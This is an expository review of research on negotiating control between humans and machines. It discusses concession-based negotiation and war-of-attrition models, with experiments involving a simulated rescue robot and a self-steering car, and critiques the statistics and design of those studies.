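*Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning* (2024) uses a more direct rule for negotiating a path. The machine uses the force between it and the person to estimate how much the person is conceding, then uses that estimate to set how much utility it will give up in the next step. It complies with a stubborn person and tends to lead a compliant one, which avoids deadlock but rewards stubbornness.

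A machine that reacts to a poor estimate can make things worse, so Rothfuß lets it cover only a fraction α of the distance to the best rate. With one unknown quantity,

$$\alpha = \max\left(1 - \frac{\sigma}{r},\; 0\right),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate and r the machine's willingness to take risks. In the example with six hypotheses, σ is 0.22 after five seconds and 0.16 after six. With r = 0.3 the machine would cover about 25% of the distance at five seconds and 46% at six. With r = 0.2 it would not move at all at five seconds.

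Rothfuß simulated such a negotiation at a junction, with a second program in the role of the driver. The time to the destination is 390 units for turning left, 140 for going straight and 80 for turning right, and the delays at the junction are 10, 0 and 40. The car's preferences depend only on the time to the destination, and the driver's only on the delay at the junction. Both start with a rate of 1. Without adaptation, they agree to go straight after 43% of the available time, according to the formula. When the car adapts, it stops conceding and waits for the driver to propose turning right, which happens after about 80% of the available time.

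The simulated driver did not adapt, but a real one might. If both sides follow the rule in the three-option example, each keeps lowering its rate in response to the other. The machine lowers its rate to 0.09 to get C, the human responds with 0.035 to get A, and the machine has to go down to 0.0064 to get C again. The agreement then comes less than a tenth of a second before the deadline. A person could not time an offer so precisely, and the machine's model of the human would be out of date as soon as it was complete. Rothfuß recommends adapting slowly, for instance only between rounds, so that each side can treat the other's rate as roughly constant. A lower limit on the rate, like the 0.1 in his simulator, also stops this cycle. His thesis leaves open how two partners who keep learning about each other would behave in the long run.

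Adaptation may still be worth the risk. Rothfuß cites independent experiments by Vahidov and colleagues in which people bargained with software as buyers and sellers. The software did better than the people. Late concessions worked well for the software in two-party bargaining, but adaptive strategies also showed promise.

### Why the partners always agree

If both partners follow the model, they reach an agreement by the deadline, because each partner's target falls to zero at the deadline and no option has a negative utility. Every option with a positive utility therefore comes up before the deadline, and options with zero utility come up at the deadline.

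Suppose that the partners reach the deadline without having agreed. Each must still have an option that it has not proposed, because if one of them had proposed everything, its offers would include the other's favourite, which the other proposed at the start, and they would have agreed. The remaining option must have a utility of zero for each partner, so both would propose it simultaneously at the deadline. The model rules out simultaneous offers after the opening ones, so the partners can't reach the deadline without having agreed.

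The proof depends on the ban on withdrawing offers, because otherwise one partner could withdraw its favourite just before the other proposed it. It also depends on the ban on simultaneous offers. If there are only two options and both partners give way at the same instant, each has now offered both, and nothing determines which one the machine should carry out.

The proof also assumes that both partners check their targets continuously. A real computer checks them at intervals, so two offers that should come a few milliseconds apart can fall into the same interval, and the software that handles the offers then has to put them in order. Offers are more likely to share an interval when the partners are stubborn, because low concession rates push all the offers into the last moments.

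The most doubtful condition is that the human follows the curve at all. A person can make one offer and then refuse to change it, in which case agreement depends entirely on the machine.

### Why patience pays

As a safeguard, Rothfuß proposes giving even the machine's worst option a utility above zero. The term 1 − u/u_max in the formula for the time of an offer is then below 1 for every option, and it stays below 1 when raised to any positive power ε. The machine therefore always proposes all its options before the deadline, including whatever the human wanted at the start.

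A human who waits will therefore always get their favourite. In the example, the machine proposes A at 7 seconds with a rate of 1, at 9.3 seconds with a rate of 0.2 and at 9.96 seconds with a rate of 0.01. Learning and adaptation can delay this proposal but not prevent it. Rothfuß acknowledges that a human could presumably take advantage of a machine that eventually gives in.

The rescaled utilities in his simulator do not quite meet the condition, because the worst road gets a utility of exactly zero. The car's last offer is therefore due at the deadline, and if the driver has not conceded by then, the tie-break decides in the driver's favour. In both versions the human has final precedence in practice. Whether the partners can still count as equal depends on whether the human uses this advantage.

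Nothing in the model discourages the human from holding out. An option's utility stays the same throughout the negotiation, so A is worth 1 to the human whether they get it after one second or after nine. This is realistic while the car is still driving towards the junction, because waiting has very little disadvantage. A person may give way earlier out of politeness, or because they assume that the machine has a good reason to hold out, but the formula includes neither motive. In Rothfuß's rival model, the war of attrition, every second of disagreement reduces utility.

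### Few options, equal judgement and no news

The model requires a short list of options that both partners know and can carry out. Rothfuß suggests at most about four, because people can attend to roughly that many things at once. He allows three seconds per option, based on typical reaction times in driving. A choice between four roads therefore gets twelve seconds, which is acceptable when the junction is still some distance away but far too long when a child runs into the street.

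Whoever writes the list of options considerably influences the result. If a designer removes B from the example and the rates are 0.5 and 1, the human still proposes C at 8.9 seconds and the machine still proposes A at 7 seconds. The human now gets A instead of the earlier compromise, B. With only two options, no compromise is possible, and whoever waits longer gets their preferred option. An operator and a robot are in this situation when they can switch only between manual driving and autonomy.

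The assumption that both partners have equally good judgement is stronger. The model accounts for how much a partner stands to lose, by that partner's own estimate, and how firm it is, but not for how likely it is to be right. Rothfuß and colleagues mention firefighters in exoskeletons with infrared sensors as a case where a machine can contribute. In thick smoke, the sensors may be a much better guide than the firefighter's eyes, and an equal negotiation would then give the firefighter's guess the same weight as the sensors' measurements.

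A partner that can estimate its own limits could correct for this through its utilities. If the machine's traffic data are old, the expected differences between the options shrink, and its utilities might be 1, 0.9 and 0.8 instead of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. With a rate of 1, it would then propose B after one second and A after two, giving way quickly because it has little to gain by holding out. Rescaling the utilities to run from 0 to 1 would undo the correction, because they would become 1, 0.5 and 0 and the machine would negotiate as firmly as if it were certain. People are not always good at judging their own certainty either, and a confident driver with bad information would hold out for too long.

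The model also assumes that neither side learns anything new during the negotiation. If the machine proposes B at 3 seconds and detects a crash on that road at 4 seconds, it cannot withdraw the offer, and the human can still accept it at 6.3 seconds. A real system would need a way to cancel an option that has become dangerous, which would break one of the conditions of the proof. Each side can also learn from the other's behaviour. A driver who sees the car hold out for C may suspect a traffic jam on the way to A and start to prefer C. The model does not allow for this kind of persuasion, since people in it concede only because time is running out.

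The 2019 version allowed for changing surroundings, and Rothfuß tried it on a car that has to avoid an obstacle. When utilities can change over time, however, a partner may have good reason to return to an earlier demand. This makes it harder to guarantee an agreement and to develop methods for learning and adaptation, so he left changing utilities out of the final model.

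## Holding out at a cost: the war of attrition

In Rothfuß's first model, the person negotiates towards a deadline and loses nothing by waiting, so the machine ends up offering whatever the person wanted. His second model adapts the war of attrition, a game in which two sides want different things, both lose more the longer they disagree, and the first to give in lets the other have its choice.

### Two animals and one prize

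The game comes from biology. *Chris Cannings A Life in Games* (2019) recounts that in 1973 John Maynard Smith and Geoff Price described models of conflicts between members of one species over a limited resource. Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition a year later. In this game, two animals want the same food or territory, the one that stays longer gets it, and both lose the time they spent waiting.

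Maynard Smith assumed that the prize is worth the same to both animals and that both know this. No fixed waiting time is then stable, because a rival could always wait slightly longer. In equilibrium, each animal leaves at a random moment. If the prize is worth 10 units and an animal loses 1 unit for each second it waits, each must have a 10% chance per second of leaving, so that its rival expects to gain as much as it loses by waiting another second. The contest then lasts five seconds on average. Each animal wins half the time, for an average gain of 5 units, but loses an average of 5 units by waiting, so it would do just as well by never competing.

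Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, call this result unsatisfactory. It disappears if the contestants value the prize differently and each knows only its own value, which is roughly the position of a human and a machine at a junction. Nalebuff and Riley credit Bishop and Cannings with solving this case in 1978.

### How long to wait

Let v be a side's stake, meaning how much more it values its own choice than the other side's. F(x) is the probability that the other side's stake is at most x, and f(x) is the corresponding density. Each side loses 1 per unit of delay. Suppose both sides follow the same rule τ(v), under which a higher stake means a longer wait.

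As time passes without a concession, each side can rule out higher and higher stakes for the other. Once it has ruled out everything below x, the chance that the other's stake lies just above x, within a small step dx, is f(x)dx/(1 − F(x)). Finding out takes τ′(x)dx of further waiting. Another step is therefore worthwhile as long as

$$v\,\frac{f(x)}{1-F(x)} > \tau'(x).$$

A side should quit when the two are equal. If the rule τ is to be right for every stake, this has to happen at x = v. A side with nothing at stake quits at once, so τ(0) = 0, and adding up the steps gives

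$$\tau(v) = \int_0^v \frac{x\,f(x)}{1-F(x)}\,dx.$$

If stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a side with stake v waits τ(v) = −v − ln(1 − v). A side with a stake of 0.5 waits 0.19, and one with a stake of 0.9 waits 1.40.

The second figure is rational, even though a side that waits 1.40 loses more than the 0.9 at stake. The time already spent can't be recovered by quitting, and near the end the other side's stake must lie between 0.9 and 1, so the other side will probably quit soon. Such long contests are also rare, and a side with a stake of 0.9 makes a net gain of 0.405 on average.

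The side with the higher stake wins because both sides follow the same rule, waiting longer when they have more at stake, and neither has to give its reasons. In the example of the driver who sees a bus ahead and the automation that has data on a truck, suppose that stakes at junctions are spread evenly between 0 and 40 seconds of travel, and that a second of disagreement is as unpleasant as a second of travel. The driver, with 14.5 seconds at stake, gives way after 3.5 seconds. The automation, with 29 seconds at stake, would have waited 22.6 seconds.

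The delay needed to find out who has more at stake uses up much of the benefit of letting that side win. With stakes spread evenly from 0 to 1, the winner's stake averages 2/3, and each side loses an average of 1/6 to delay, which leaves the pair with 1/3. Tossing a coin or always obeying the same leader would leave them with 1/2. The war of attrition can do better than a coin toss if most stakes are small and a few are very large, because a coin toss picks the wrong side in half of the cases where only one side has a very large stake.

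In the simulated car, disagreeing doesn't lengthen the trip, because the car keeps driving towards the junction. It mostly causes irritation and takes attention. These effects may be small, but if so, they also put little pressure on anyone to concede.

### Rising costs and several stages

*The n-Stage War of Attrition and its Inverse Game* (Rothfuß, Tanaka and colleagues, 2020) adapted the game to people and machines, and Rothfuß sets it out in full in his thesis. He rejected the differential games that Flad used for the accelerator pedal because their solution methods assume the players follow compatible paths. He also rejected a well-known bargaining game in which players take turns proposing how to split a prize, because a choice between roads can't be split and people don't wait for their turn.

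His first change concerns the cost of delay. Instead of growing by 1 per unit of time, it follows a function c(t) that starts at zero and always rises. It is the same for both sides, and both know it. A side now quits when the accumulated cost reaches the value of the integral:

$$\tau(v) = c^{-1}\!\left(\int_0^v \frac{x\,f(x)}{1-F(x)}\,dx\right).$$

With c(t) = (t/10)², where t is in seconds, the penalty for disagreement grows slowly at first and then faster. A side with a stake of 0.5 holds out for up to 4.4 seconds, and a side with a stake of 0.9 for up to 11.8 seconds.

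This replaces the hard deadline of the negotiation model with a soft one. Rothfuß recommends making the cost at the deadline about equal to the largest possible difference in utility, which is 1 in this example. A partner with a stake above 0.84 then holds out for more than ten seconds. Both partners hold out that long in about 2.5% of conflicts. If the designer makes the cost rise steeply to 3 just before the deadline, that share falls below 0.1%, but the partners with the highest stakes all concede in the last moments.

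The second change allows more than two options. The partners make offers as in the negotiation model, and each new offer ends one stage and starts the next. A partner's stake in a stage is the difference in utility between its latest offer and its next-best option.

Of the three options in the negotiation example, the human values A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0.2, while the machine values C at 1, B at 0.7 and A at 0.3. Each believes the other's stakes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the cost is again (t/10)². The machine has 0.3 at stake in the first stage and the human has 0.4, so the machine concedes first and offers B after 2.4 seconds.

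The human has conceded nothing, so their original plan still applies, and they offer B after 3.3 seconds, which settles the conflict. The machine had to make a new plan after it conceded. It had learned that the human's stake was above 0.3, so it dropped the lower values from its estimate and would have offered A after 5.0 seconds.

These calculations rest on the strong assumption that each side treats the current stage as the last. In the example, the machine offers B as if that would end the matter, although the human has not yet agreed to B. Rothfuß makes this assumption because people seldom think many moves ahead, and because a player who considered every possible continuation would need numerical methods that become almost unmanageable with more than three options.

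The assumption leaves out a reason to concede early. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, studies a contest in which the players can give up part of the prize. Doing so can help a player if it weakens the opponent's incentive to fight more than the player's own. For instance, by offering B, the machine halves what the human can still gain by holding out, from 0.8 (the difference between A and C) to 0.4 (the difference between A and B). A machine that looked one stage ahead might therefore offer B immediately.

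### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

If each side has private information, such as its stake, a Nash equilibrium requires each to maximise its expected result, given what it believes about the other. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires that each side's strategy be the best one at every point in the game, given its current belief, and that this belief take account of what the other side has done so far. In the simplest example, each side knows after 0.19 units of silence that the other's stake is above 0.5, so a strategy that still allowed for a stake of 0.3 would not meet these requirements.

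Rothfuß proves that his staged strategies form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if each side treats every stage as the last. A partner who looked further ahead might do better with another strategy. The derivation also assumes that both sides follow the same waiting curve, which is correct only if their stakes have the same distribution.

He also calls the equilibrium unique, and this holds at most among strategies that are the same for both sides. Nalebuff and Riley showed in 1985 that the game generally has a continuum of other equilibria, in which one side is more aggressive. With stakes spread evenly from 0 to 1, a human with stake h and a machine with stake m can quit at the same moment whenever

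$$\frac{m}{1-m} = k\,\frac{h}{1-h},$$

where k can be any positive number. The symmetric equilibrium has k = 1. With k = 1/9, a machine with a stake of 0.5 waits as long as a human with a stake of 0.9, so it beats a human with a stake of 0.8. The side with less at stake wins, yet neither can gain by changing its own rule.

Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, confirm that the game generically has a continuum of perfect Bayesian equilibria. The form of the continuum depends on the distribution of stakes. For evenly spread stakes, their criterion gives the case described by k, which leaves open how aggressive each side is relative to the other.

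Nalebuff and Riley find that any visible difference between the contestants, even one that doesn't affect what they gain or lose, can support such an equilibrium. They use this to explain pecking orders among animals. The difference between a human and a machine is very visible, so drivers could come to expect that the car always holds out, or that it always gives in, and either expectation could sustain itself.

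One way to get a unique equilibrium is to assume a small chance that a contestant never concedes. Nalebuff and Riley show that this leaves only the symmetric equilibrium if the chance and the distribution of stakes are the same for both sides. Pęski (2021) uses stubborn players for the same purpose in a model of bargaining. However, a designer can't simply assume such a chance, because people would have to believe that the machine might never concede, and the machine would have to allow for the same possibility in people.

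### Inferring costs and stakes from behaviour

To use the formula, a machine needs a cost function that suits people. Rothfuß estimated one from how long volunteers held out in a computer task. Every option displayed its value to the volunteer in points, so he knew their stakes. He assumed that they considered all stakes on the other side equally likely, and that their cost function had the form

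$$c(t) = \theta_1\, t^{\theta_2}.$$

A program then searched for the two parameters whose predicted waiting times came closest to the observed ones, with a penalty if the model predicted too many or too few offers. Because there are two unknowns, the search needs at least two informative concessions.

Suppose someone gives up a stake of 0.3 after 2.4 seconds in one round and a stake of 0.6 after 5.6 seconds in another. The integral is 0.057 for the first stake and 0.316 for the second, which is 5.6 times as large. The second wait is about 2.4 times as long as the first. Since 2.4 squared is roughly 5.6, the exponent θ₂ is about 2.

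The average exponent among the volunteers was 1.95, so Rothfuß proposes a quadratic cost function as a starting point. But a single cost function fitted even one person poorly across rounds with different point values, and using one function for all the volunteers made no significant further difference. The model assumes a known cost that depends only on time. The estimate also depends on what people believed about their opponent. If they expected it to give in soon, they would have held out for longer, and the method would have underestimated their cost of delay.

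Once the cost function is fixed, the machine can infer the human's stake from how long they wait before conceding, which is the inverse game in the title of the 2020 paper. With a cost of 1 per unit of time, a human who concedes after 0.19 must have had a stake of 0.5, provided that they follow the formula and expect evenly spread stakes. If the machine concedes first, it can infer only that the human's stake was higher than the one corresponding to that waiting time. In both cases it combines the new evidence with its previous estimate, giving every observation equal weight. For example, if the machine concedes at 0.19 in the first stage, its estimate of the probability that a human stake exceeds 0.5 rises from 50% to 75%.

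The method assumes that the human knows the distribution of the machine's stakes and plays the equilibrium strategy, but the machine's own strategy keeps changing as it learns. Rothfuß acknowledges this chicken-and-egg problem.

### Negotiation or attrition

| | Negotiation model | n-stage war of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to concede | Deadline approaches | Disagreement becomes more expensive |
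| What the machine needs to know about the human | Concession rate and the weights of their preferences | Distribution of their stakes and a common cost function |
| Content of an offer | An option, possibly with a level of importance | An option only |
| Deadline | Hard | Soft |
| Agreement guaranteed | Yes, if both follow the model | No |
| Machine's behaviour at the end | Gives in | May insist |

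A negotiating machine tries to learn the concession rate and preferences of the particular person it is dealing with. In the war of attrition, a machine can start with only a rough estimate of how much people usually have at stake, but a poor estimate affects its behaviour from the first second.

Neither model suits an emergency. Rothfuß considers negotiation better when time is short, because it guarantees an agreement, and the war of attrition better when the main problem is uncertainty about the other side.

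In the war of attrition, shown in the last row of the table, the machine's waiting time can exceed the time available, so the human can no longer win just by waiting. The waiting time can even be infinite if the machine's stake is at least as high as any it considers possible for the human.

The mathematics does not determine whether the human or the machine decides when time runs out. In his simulator, Rothfuß gave the final decision to the machine. He writes that, for regulatory and ethical reasons, it rests with the human when the consequences are serious, but that the machine could have it in matters of comfort.

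Giving the machine final precedence also changes how it should act before the time limit. With a cost of (t/10)² and a limit of ten seconds, the formula has a machine with a stake of 0.8 concede after nine seconds. But waiting one more second would cost it only 0.19 and secure a choice worth 0.8, so it should never concede. The same is true of every stake above 0.63. Machines with lower stakes would concede within about six seconds, so a driver who understood this would have no reason to hold out any longer. Because the formula does not account for the limit, a machine that follows it concedes more readily than it needs to.

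### Scales, estimates and ordinary people

The side with the higher stake can win only if both sides measure stakes on the same scale. This is easy if both count seconds of travel, but hard if the driver's stake is comfort and the machine's is fuel. Whoever converts litres of fuel into utility decides how long the machine holds out. If a designer doubles all the machine's utilities, a stake of 0.4 becomes 0.8, and the waiting time in the ten-second example rises from 3.3 to 9.0 seconds, although nothing about the road has changed.

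The simulator's rescaling of utilities causes a similar problem. With only two roads, the machine's stake is always 1, so if it models human stakes as lying between 0 and 1, the formula gives an infinite waiting time.

The costs of delay to the driver and the car are also hard to compare. A driver may find an argument with the car tiring, but the car's cost is only a number in its program. The designer can make both appear to suffer equally, as the formula requires, but only the driver has anything to lose by waiting.

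A wrong estimate of the human's stakes can make the machine hold out far too long. If both sides' stakes range from 0 to 2 but the machine assumes that they range from 0 to 1, a machine with a stake of 0.9 plans to wait 11.8 seconds when it should give way after 5.4. It takes the human's failure to concede so far as a sign that their stake is close to 1 and that they are about to concede. The longer the human holds out, the higher the machine's estimate of the chance that they will concede in the next moment.

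People may also not reason as the equilibrium requires. In an equilibrium, each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's, with no limit on how many steps ahead the players think. Rothfuß cites experiments that measure how many steps ahead people do think in games. A level 0 player acts at random, a level 1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, and so on. Most people were between levels 1 and 3.

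Some people concede early out of politeness. To the machine, a driver with a stake of 0.8 who gives way after 2.4 seconds looks like one with a stake of 0.3. If this happens often, the machine learns that human stakes are low and holds out for longer. With a stake of 0.5, it waits 4.4 seconds if it expects human stakes of up to 1, but 7.6 seconds if it expects them to stop at 0.6. A driver who refuses to give way raises the machine's estimate of human stakes, and if it comes to expect stakes of up to 2, it concedes after 2.7 seconds. Over many junctions, considerate drivers would get their way less often than stubborn ones with the same amount at stake.

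## What the experiments found

Both of Rothfuß's models assume that people give way gradually, holding out longer if they have more at stake and yielding more readily as time runs out. In 2020 he compared this assumption with the behaviour of volunteers. He then had people negotiate with a simulated rescue robot and a simulated car.

### How people give way

Rothfuß emailed volunteers a program, and they played against it alone for up to fifteen minutes. Twenty-seven unpaid people took part, with an average age of 29. Two thirds were research associates, engineers or students. Rothfuß had planned to observe pairs of people settling disagreements, but the German pandemic rules of early summer 2020 did not allow it.

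Each round showed four buttons, each worth between one and seven points. Participants proposed options by clicking on them, and could add more but not withdraw any. The program did the same, based on its own point values, which participants could not see. Once both had proposed the same option, the participant received its points. If they did not agree within twelve seconds, the participant received nothing. In most rounds the program conceded steadily, at a concession rate of 1. In a quarter of the rounds it proposed one or two options and then no more, so that people would not assume it always had to agree.

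People's estimated concession rates varied widely in ordinary rounds, from 0.001 to 2.8. Someone whose options are worth 7, 5, 3 and 1 points would propose the five-point option at the last moment with the lowest rate, and after about half a second with the highest. In the rounds that Rothfuß used to test his models, the average rate was 0.2. At that rate, the same person would propose the five-point option after 9.6 seconds and the three-point option after 11.1.

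At least five participants clicked on their favourite and then did nothing until the last second, regardless of the points. Rothfuß takes this as a sign that the task did not get everyone to weigh the options. But waiting was also sensible, because there was no penalty for it. Suppose the program values the same four options at 1, 3, 5 and 7. It proposes the participant's three-point option after four seconds and the five-point option after eight, so someone who waits until the eleventh second can take the five points. These participants may have discovered within a few minutes that people have no reason to concede early under the negotiation model.

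To test how well the two models fit, Rothfuß selected rounds in which a participant had made at least two concessions and searched for the parameters that best reproduced the timing of those concessions. The largest timing error in a round averaged 0.42 seconds with either model. He considers both models suitable because this is less than a human reaction time of two to three seconds.

This is weak support. After excluding three people who had not tried to score, the study had 24 participants, who played up to 576 rounds in the first part of the test. Only 62 rounds, from 16 people, had enough concessions. Each of these rounds provided two or three informative times, and the war of attrition model has two adjustable parameters, so its curve can often pass through all the points. In one round its error was less than a ten-thousandth of a millisecond. The study also gives no reason to prefer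 one model to the other, and does not compare either with a simple rule such as "wait until the eleventh second".

The war of attrition's errors grew when one cost function covered several rounds. They averaged 0.67 seconds with a separate function for each person and type of round, 3.6 seconds with one function per person, and 4.4 seconds, more than a third of the round, with one function for everyone.

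Rothfuß also checked whether people changed their concession rates when their own points changed. The negotiation model assumes that they don't, and he found no significant change in 19 of 23 participants. But each person played each type of round only three times, so the test could easily have missed a change. In a second part, people could mark a proposal as important with a double or triple click, which lost them one or two points, but a quarter of them never did.

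### Negotiating with a rescue robot

*A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) applied the negotiation model to the expert-guided switcher from Birmingham. To change the level of automation, the operator or the program now has to propose the change, and the two then have four seconds to agree.

The program values the current level at 1 minus the robot's error, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other level at a constant 0.8. It therefore wants a change once the error exceeds 0.2. If the operator disagrees, it holds out for

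$$t = 4\,\mathrm{s} \cdot (\Delta u)^{\varepsilon},$$

where Δu is the difference between the two values and ε the program's concession rate. With an error of 0.5 the difference is 0.3, and at a rate of 0.2 the program would give way after 3.1 seconds. The difference can never exceed 0.8, so the program always gives way before the four seconds are up. An operator who holds out therefore wins every time.

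Rothfuß's thesis describes the experiment in detail. Ten experienced robot operators, nine of them men, drove a simulated robot twice through a disaster scene of about 720 square metres, once with each switcher and in varying order. They had to reach the far end quickly and without collisions. Between the start and the destination lay four areas that gave the operator or the program a reason to change the level:

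- In the second area, noise in the laser readings slowed the autonomous robot for 15 seconds. The operator had a reason to take over, and the program had no reason to object.
- In the third, the operator had to inspect a victim and find three red balls nearby. As with the hazard signs in Birmingham, the program treated the detour as poor driving and tried to switch to autonomy.
- In the fourth, the operator had to add three-digit numbers for 15 seconds, which gave both sides a reason to prefer autonomy.
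- The fifth area contained another victim and three more balls, and so the same conflict as the third.

| Average of ten operators | Original switcher | With negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time (seconds) | 238.4 | 231.4 |
| Collisions | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Conflicts, or negotiations that avoided one | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX questionnaire) | 51.7 | 38.8 |

Rothfuß did not test these differences for significance because the sample was small. A paired t-test on his published figures for each operator gives p-values of about 0.004 for collisions, 0.08 for workload and 0.15 for time, so only the drop in collisions is unlikely to be due to chance. No operator collided more often with negotiation than without it. The effect on workload was less consistent, and one operator's score rose from 19 to 47 with negotiation.

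The timing of the collisions supports the idea that fighting over control is dangerous. With the original switcher, 12 of the 18 collisions happened during conflicts, while only one of the eight with the new switcher happened during a negotiation. The remaining collisions were almost equal in number, six with the original switcher and seven with the new one. The robot's sensors could not detect some boxes near the balls, so a sudden switch to autonomy could send the robot into one while the operator was busy trying to regain control.

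The third row of the table compares two different kinds of event. Conflicts are cases where one side aggressively overrode the other's choice, and negotiations are cases where the two sides prevented such an override. The operator and the program still disagreed about seven times per run, but they settled their disagreements with less damage.

Eight of the ten operators found the original switcher more intrusive than negotiation. Five found negotiation more intuitive, while four favoured the switcher on that point. One operator warned that people concentrating on the task might miss a negotiation. At least four wanted more direct influence, for instance immediate control whenever they asked for it and negotiation only when the robot wanted control, which would make the human the leader.

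The experiment compared negotiation only with the original switcher, which Chiou and colleagues had not shown to be better than giving the operator a plain button. Since the negotiating switcher lets a determined operator win every dispute, its success could come from the operator having the final say as much as from the equal right to act.

Methods that do not negotiate have also reduced conflicts. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* reports that, in a simulation with 13 participants, a switcher that estimates the operator's attention and intentions led to fewer conflicts and collisions but did not significantly improve driving time.

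*Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems* (2023), by Ramesh, Braun and colleagues from Birmingham and Karlsruhe, instead tested a program that plans ahead. The program divides the route into stretches and chooses the level of automation expected to keep the robot in the best condition on each one. The researchers told participants that human and program had equal authority and that neither was ultimately in charge. Among the 14 people with usable data, the predictive program caused fewer conflicts than the original switcher, but driving time again did not differ significantly. The researchers had entered in advance which stretches had laser noise or uneven ground, an advantage that a robot in an unknown building would lack.

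The switchers with better information and foresight prevent some of the disagreements that negotiation can only settle. No published test seems to compare these approaches directly, and a robot could combine them. Several operators in the negotiation experiment suggested such a combination when they said the robot should understand what they were doing, so that they wouldn't have to repeat their choice.

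### Four ways to run a car

In the driving experiment, Rothfuß had 33 people, 27 of them men, cross a simulated city four times in the self-steering car. The driver led on one trip and the car led on another. On the other two, the car used the negotiation model or the war of attrition. The order of the trips varied, and nobody knew which design was active. The streets were the same each time, but Rothfuß rotated the map so that participants wouldn't recognise them.

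The city was a grid of 12 by 8 junctions. On the best route, drivers had to choose a direction 17 times, and the trip took about six minutes. The experimenter arranged the traffic so that driver and car had strong and opposite preferences at 29 junctions. At another 33 only one of them had much to lose, and at 30 they agreed from the start. The driver had to propose a direction first, because participants in the concession study had often waited for the program and reacted just before the deadline.

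After each junction, the screen showed how much time the choice had lost compared with the best one, and the total lost so far. After each trip, participants rated their satisfaction, how reliable the car's behaviour was, and how intuitive and transparent the interaction was.

Rothfuß used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the trips and produces a number H that grows with the difference in rank between the groups. With two groups, an H above 3.84 is unlikely to arise by chance. If all 33 people completed all four trips, dividing H by 131 (the number of trips minus one) gives the share of the variation in ranks that goes with the type of design:

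| Measure | H, equal designs against leaders | Share of variation | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra travel time | 72.1 | 55% | Equal designs |
| Satisfaction | 83.8 | 64% | Equal designs |
| Reliability | 52.5 | 40% | Equal designs |
| Intuitiveness | 24.2 | 18% | Equal designs |
| Transparency | 7.6 | 6% | Leaders |

These effects are very large, except for the one on transparency. Only the human-led car was significantly more transparent than the equal designs. The machine-led car was not, even though it never changed its decisions, so a fixed rule alone does not make a machine easy to understand.

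One of the two H values for travel time must be wrong. Comparing all four designs separately gives 64.8, which is lower than the 72.1 from the comparison with fewer groups, but splitting the same trips into more groups can't lower H. Both values are far above their thresholds, so the conclusion still holds. It's harder to say how many seconds equal authority saved, because the thesis shows the extra travel times in a chart without printing the medians.

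Rothfuß writes that the two designs with a leader did not differ significantly in travel time, and uses this to argue that he had not handicapped the machine leader. But his table gives p = 0.042 for that comparison, which is significant at his threshold of 0.05.

Negotiation and the war of attrition did not differ significantly on any measure, although the driver had final precedence in one and the car in the other. Perhaps most pairs agreed before the deadline, so the tie-break seldom mattered. It would help to know how often each side gave way. Rothfuß recommends this measure, called the "balance of conceding", for such experiments, but the driving study's results cover only travel time and the questionnaire.

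### Could a leader have won?

The car had false information about the next junction at 21 of the 92 places where the pair had to decide, including six of the 17 on the best route. Drivers knew nothing about the traffic beyond that junction. Rothfuß intended this, as one of his stated requirements for such an experiment is that neither partner can always outperform the other. His map of the city shows that neither the driver's information alone nor the car's leads to the best route, so a leader who used only their own information had to lose time.

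The result still isn't trivial, because the two sides exchanged only proposals, not figures, and could have wasted their nine seconds refusing to give way. They found better routes, which suggests that people and machines can learn something useful from how firmly the other side insists. But the experiment can't show how often real drivers and cars have such complementary knowledge. A machine leader might do best if the car's traffic data were nearly always right, and a human leader might do best if the car knew little that the driver didn't.

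The screen also showed the human leader which direction the car preferred, but not the delays behind that preference. If it had shown the expected delay beyond the next junction for each road, the driver could have added the delay visible ahead and chosen the fastest road every time, without any negotiation. Rothfuß left out designs that support the driver's decision because he considered the situations too clear for such support to be effective. But his human leaders lost time because they lacked the car's information. The decisive test would be to compare equal partners with a well-informed driver, which the experiments did not do.

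The questionnaire has a related problem, because participants could watch the extra travel time accumulate on the screen, and their satisfaction was strongly correlated with it (−0.81 on average). They may have liked the equal designs because these produced good scores. Some comments were about the interaction itself, such as those that noted a "will to compromise" or called the leading car "too dominant". But when participants led, they criticised the car for "taking no responsibility", which could equally be a complaint that it let them make mistakes. Hiding the score until the end, or arranging the traffic so that every design did equally well, would show how much people value equality for its own sake.

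The robot, the victims and the traffic were all simulated, so the experiments put no people or property at risk. Nobody used the steering wheel or pedals in the driving study, and a wrong turn wasted only a few seconds. Drivers who are late for work or have a frightened passenger may be much less tolerant of conflicts with the car. The participants were also few and mostly young, with average ages of about 30 in all three studies. The driving sessions lasted an hour at most, which is too short to show whether people learn to exploit a car that yields to them or get tired of negotiating at every junction.

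### Later work

The driving experiment appeared in 2023 as a journal article, *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making Outperforms Individualism and Autonomy*. Its title makes as strong a claim as the thesis, according to which the experiment "evidently reveals" a human preference for equality. The abstract concludes only that designing machines as equal partners "may be beneficial". The article reports the same experiment as the thesis, so it does not add independent evidence.

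No independent group seems to have repeated the driving study or the negotiation with the robot, and no field test of either model seems to exist as of October 2026. The evidence that equal authority works better than having a leader when choosing what to do therefore comes mainly from one simulator study by the people who developed the equal designs. It is promising, but not strong enough to base a car's design on.

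Newer work is relevant to the question but does not settle it. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a person and a robot can each propose, accept or decline requests in ordinary language. Both have an equal right to refuse, and a sentence can convey a reason, which a tap on a direction cannot.

The German KoFFI project has tested cooperation between driver and car on public roads. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Safely on the road as a man-machine team* describes the car's "guardian angel" function, which can take over and bring the vehicle to a controlled stop. Specialists in ethics and law helped the developers decide when it should intervene. In those situations the car's decision overrides the driver's, so the project did not test equal authority.

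## What goes wrong when nobody has the last word

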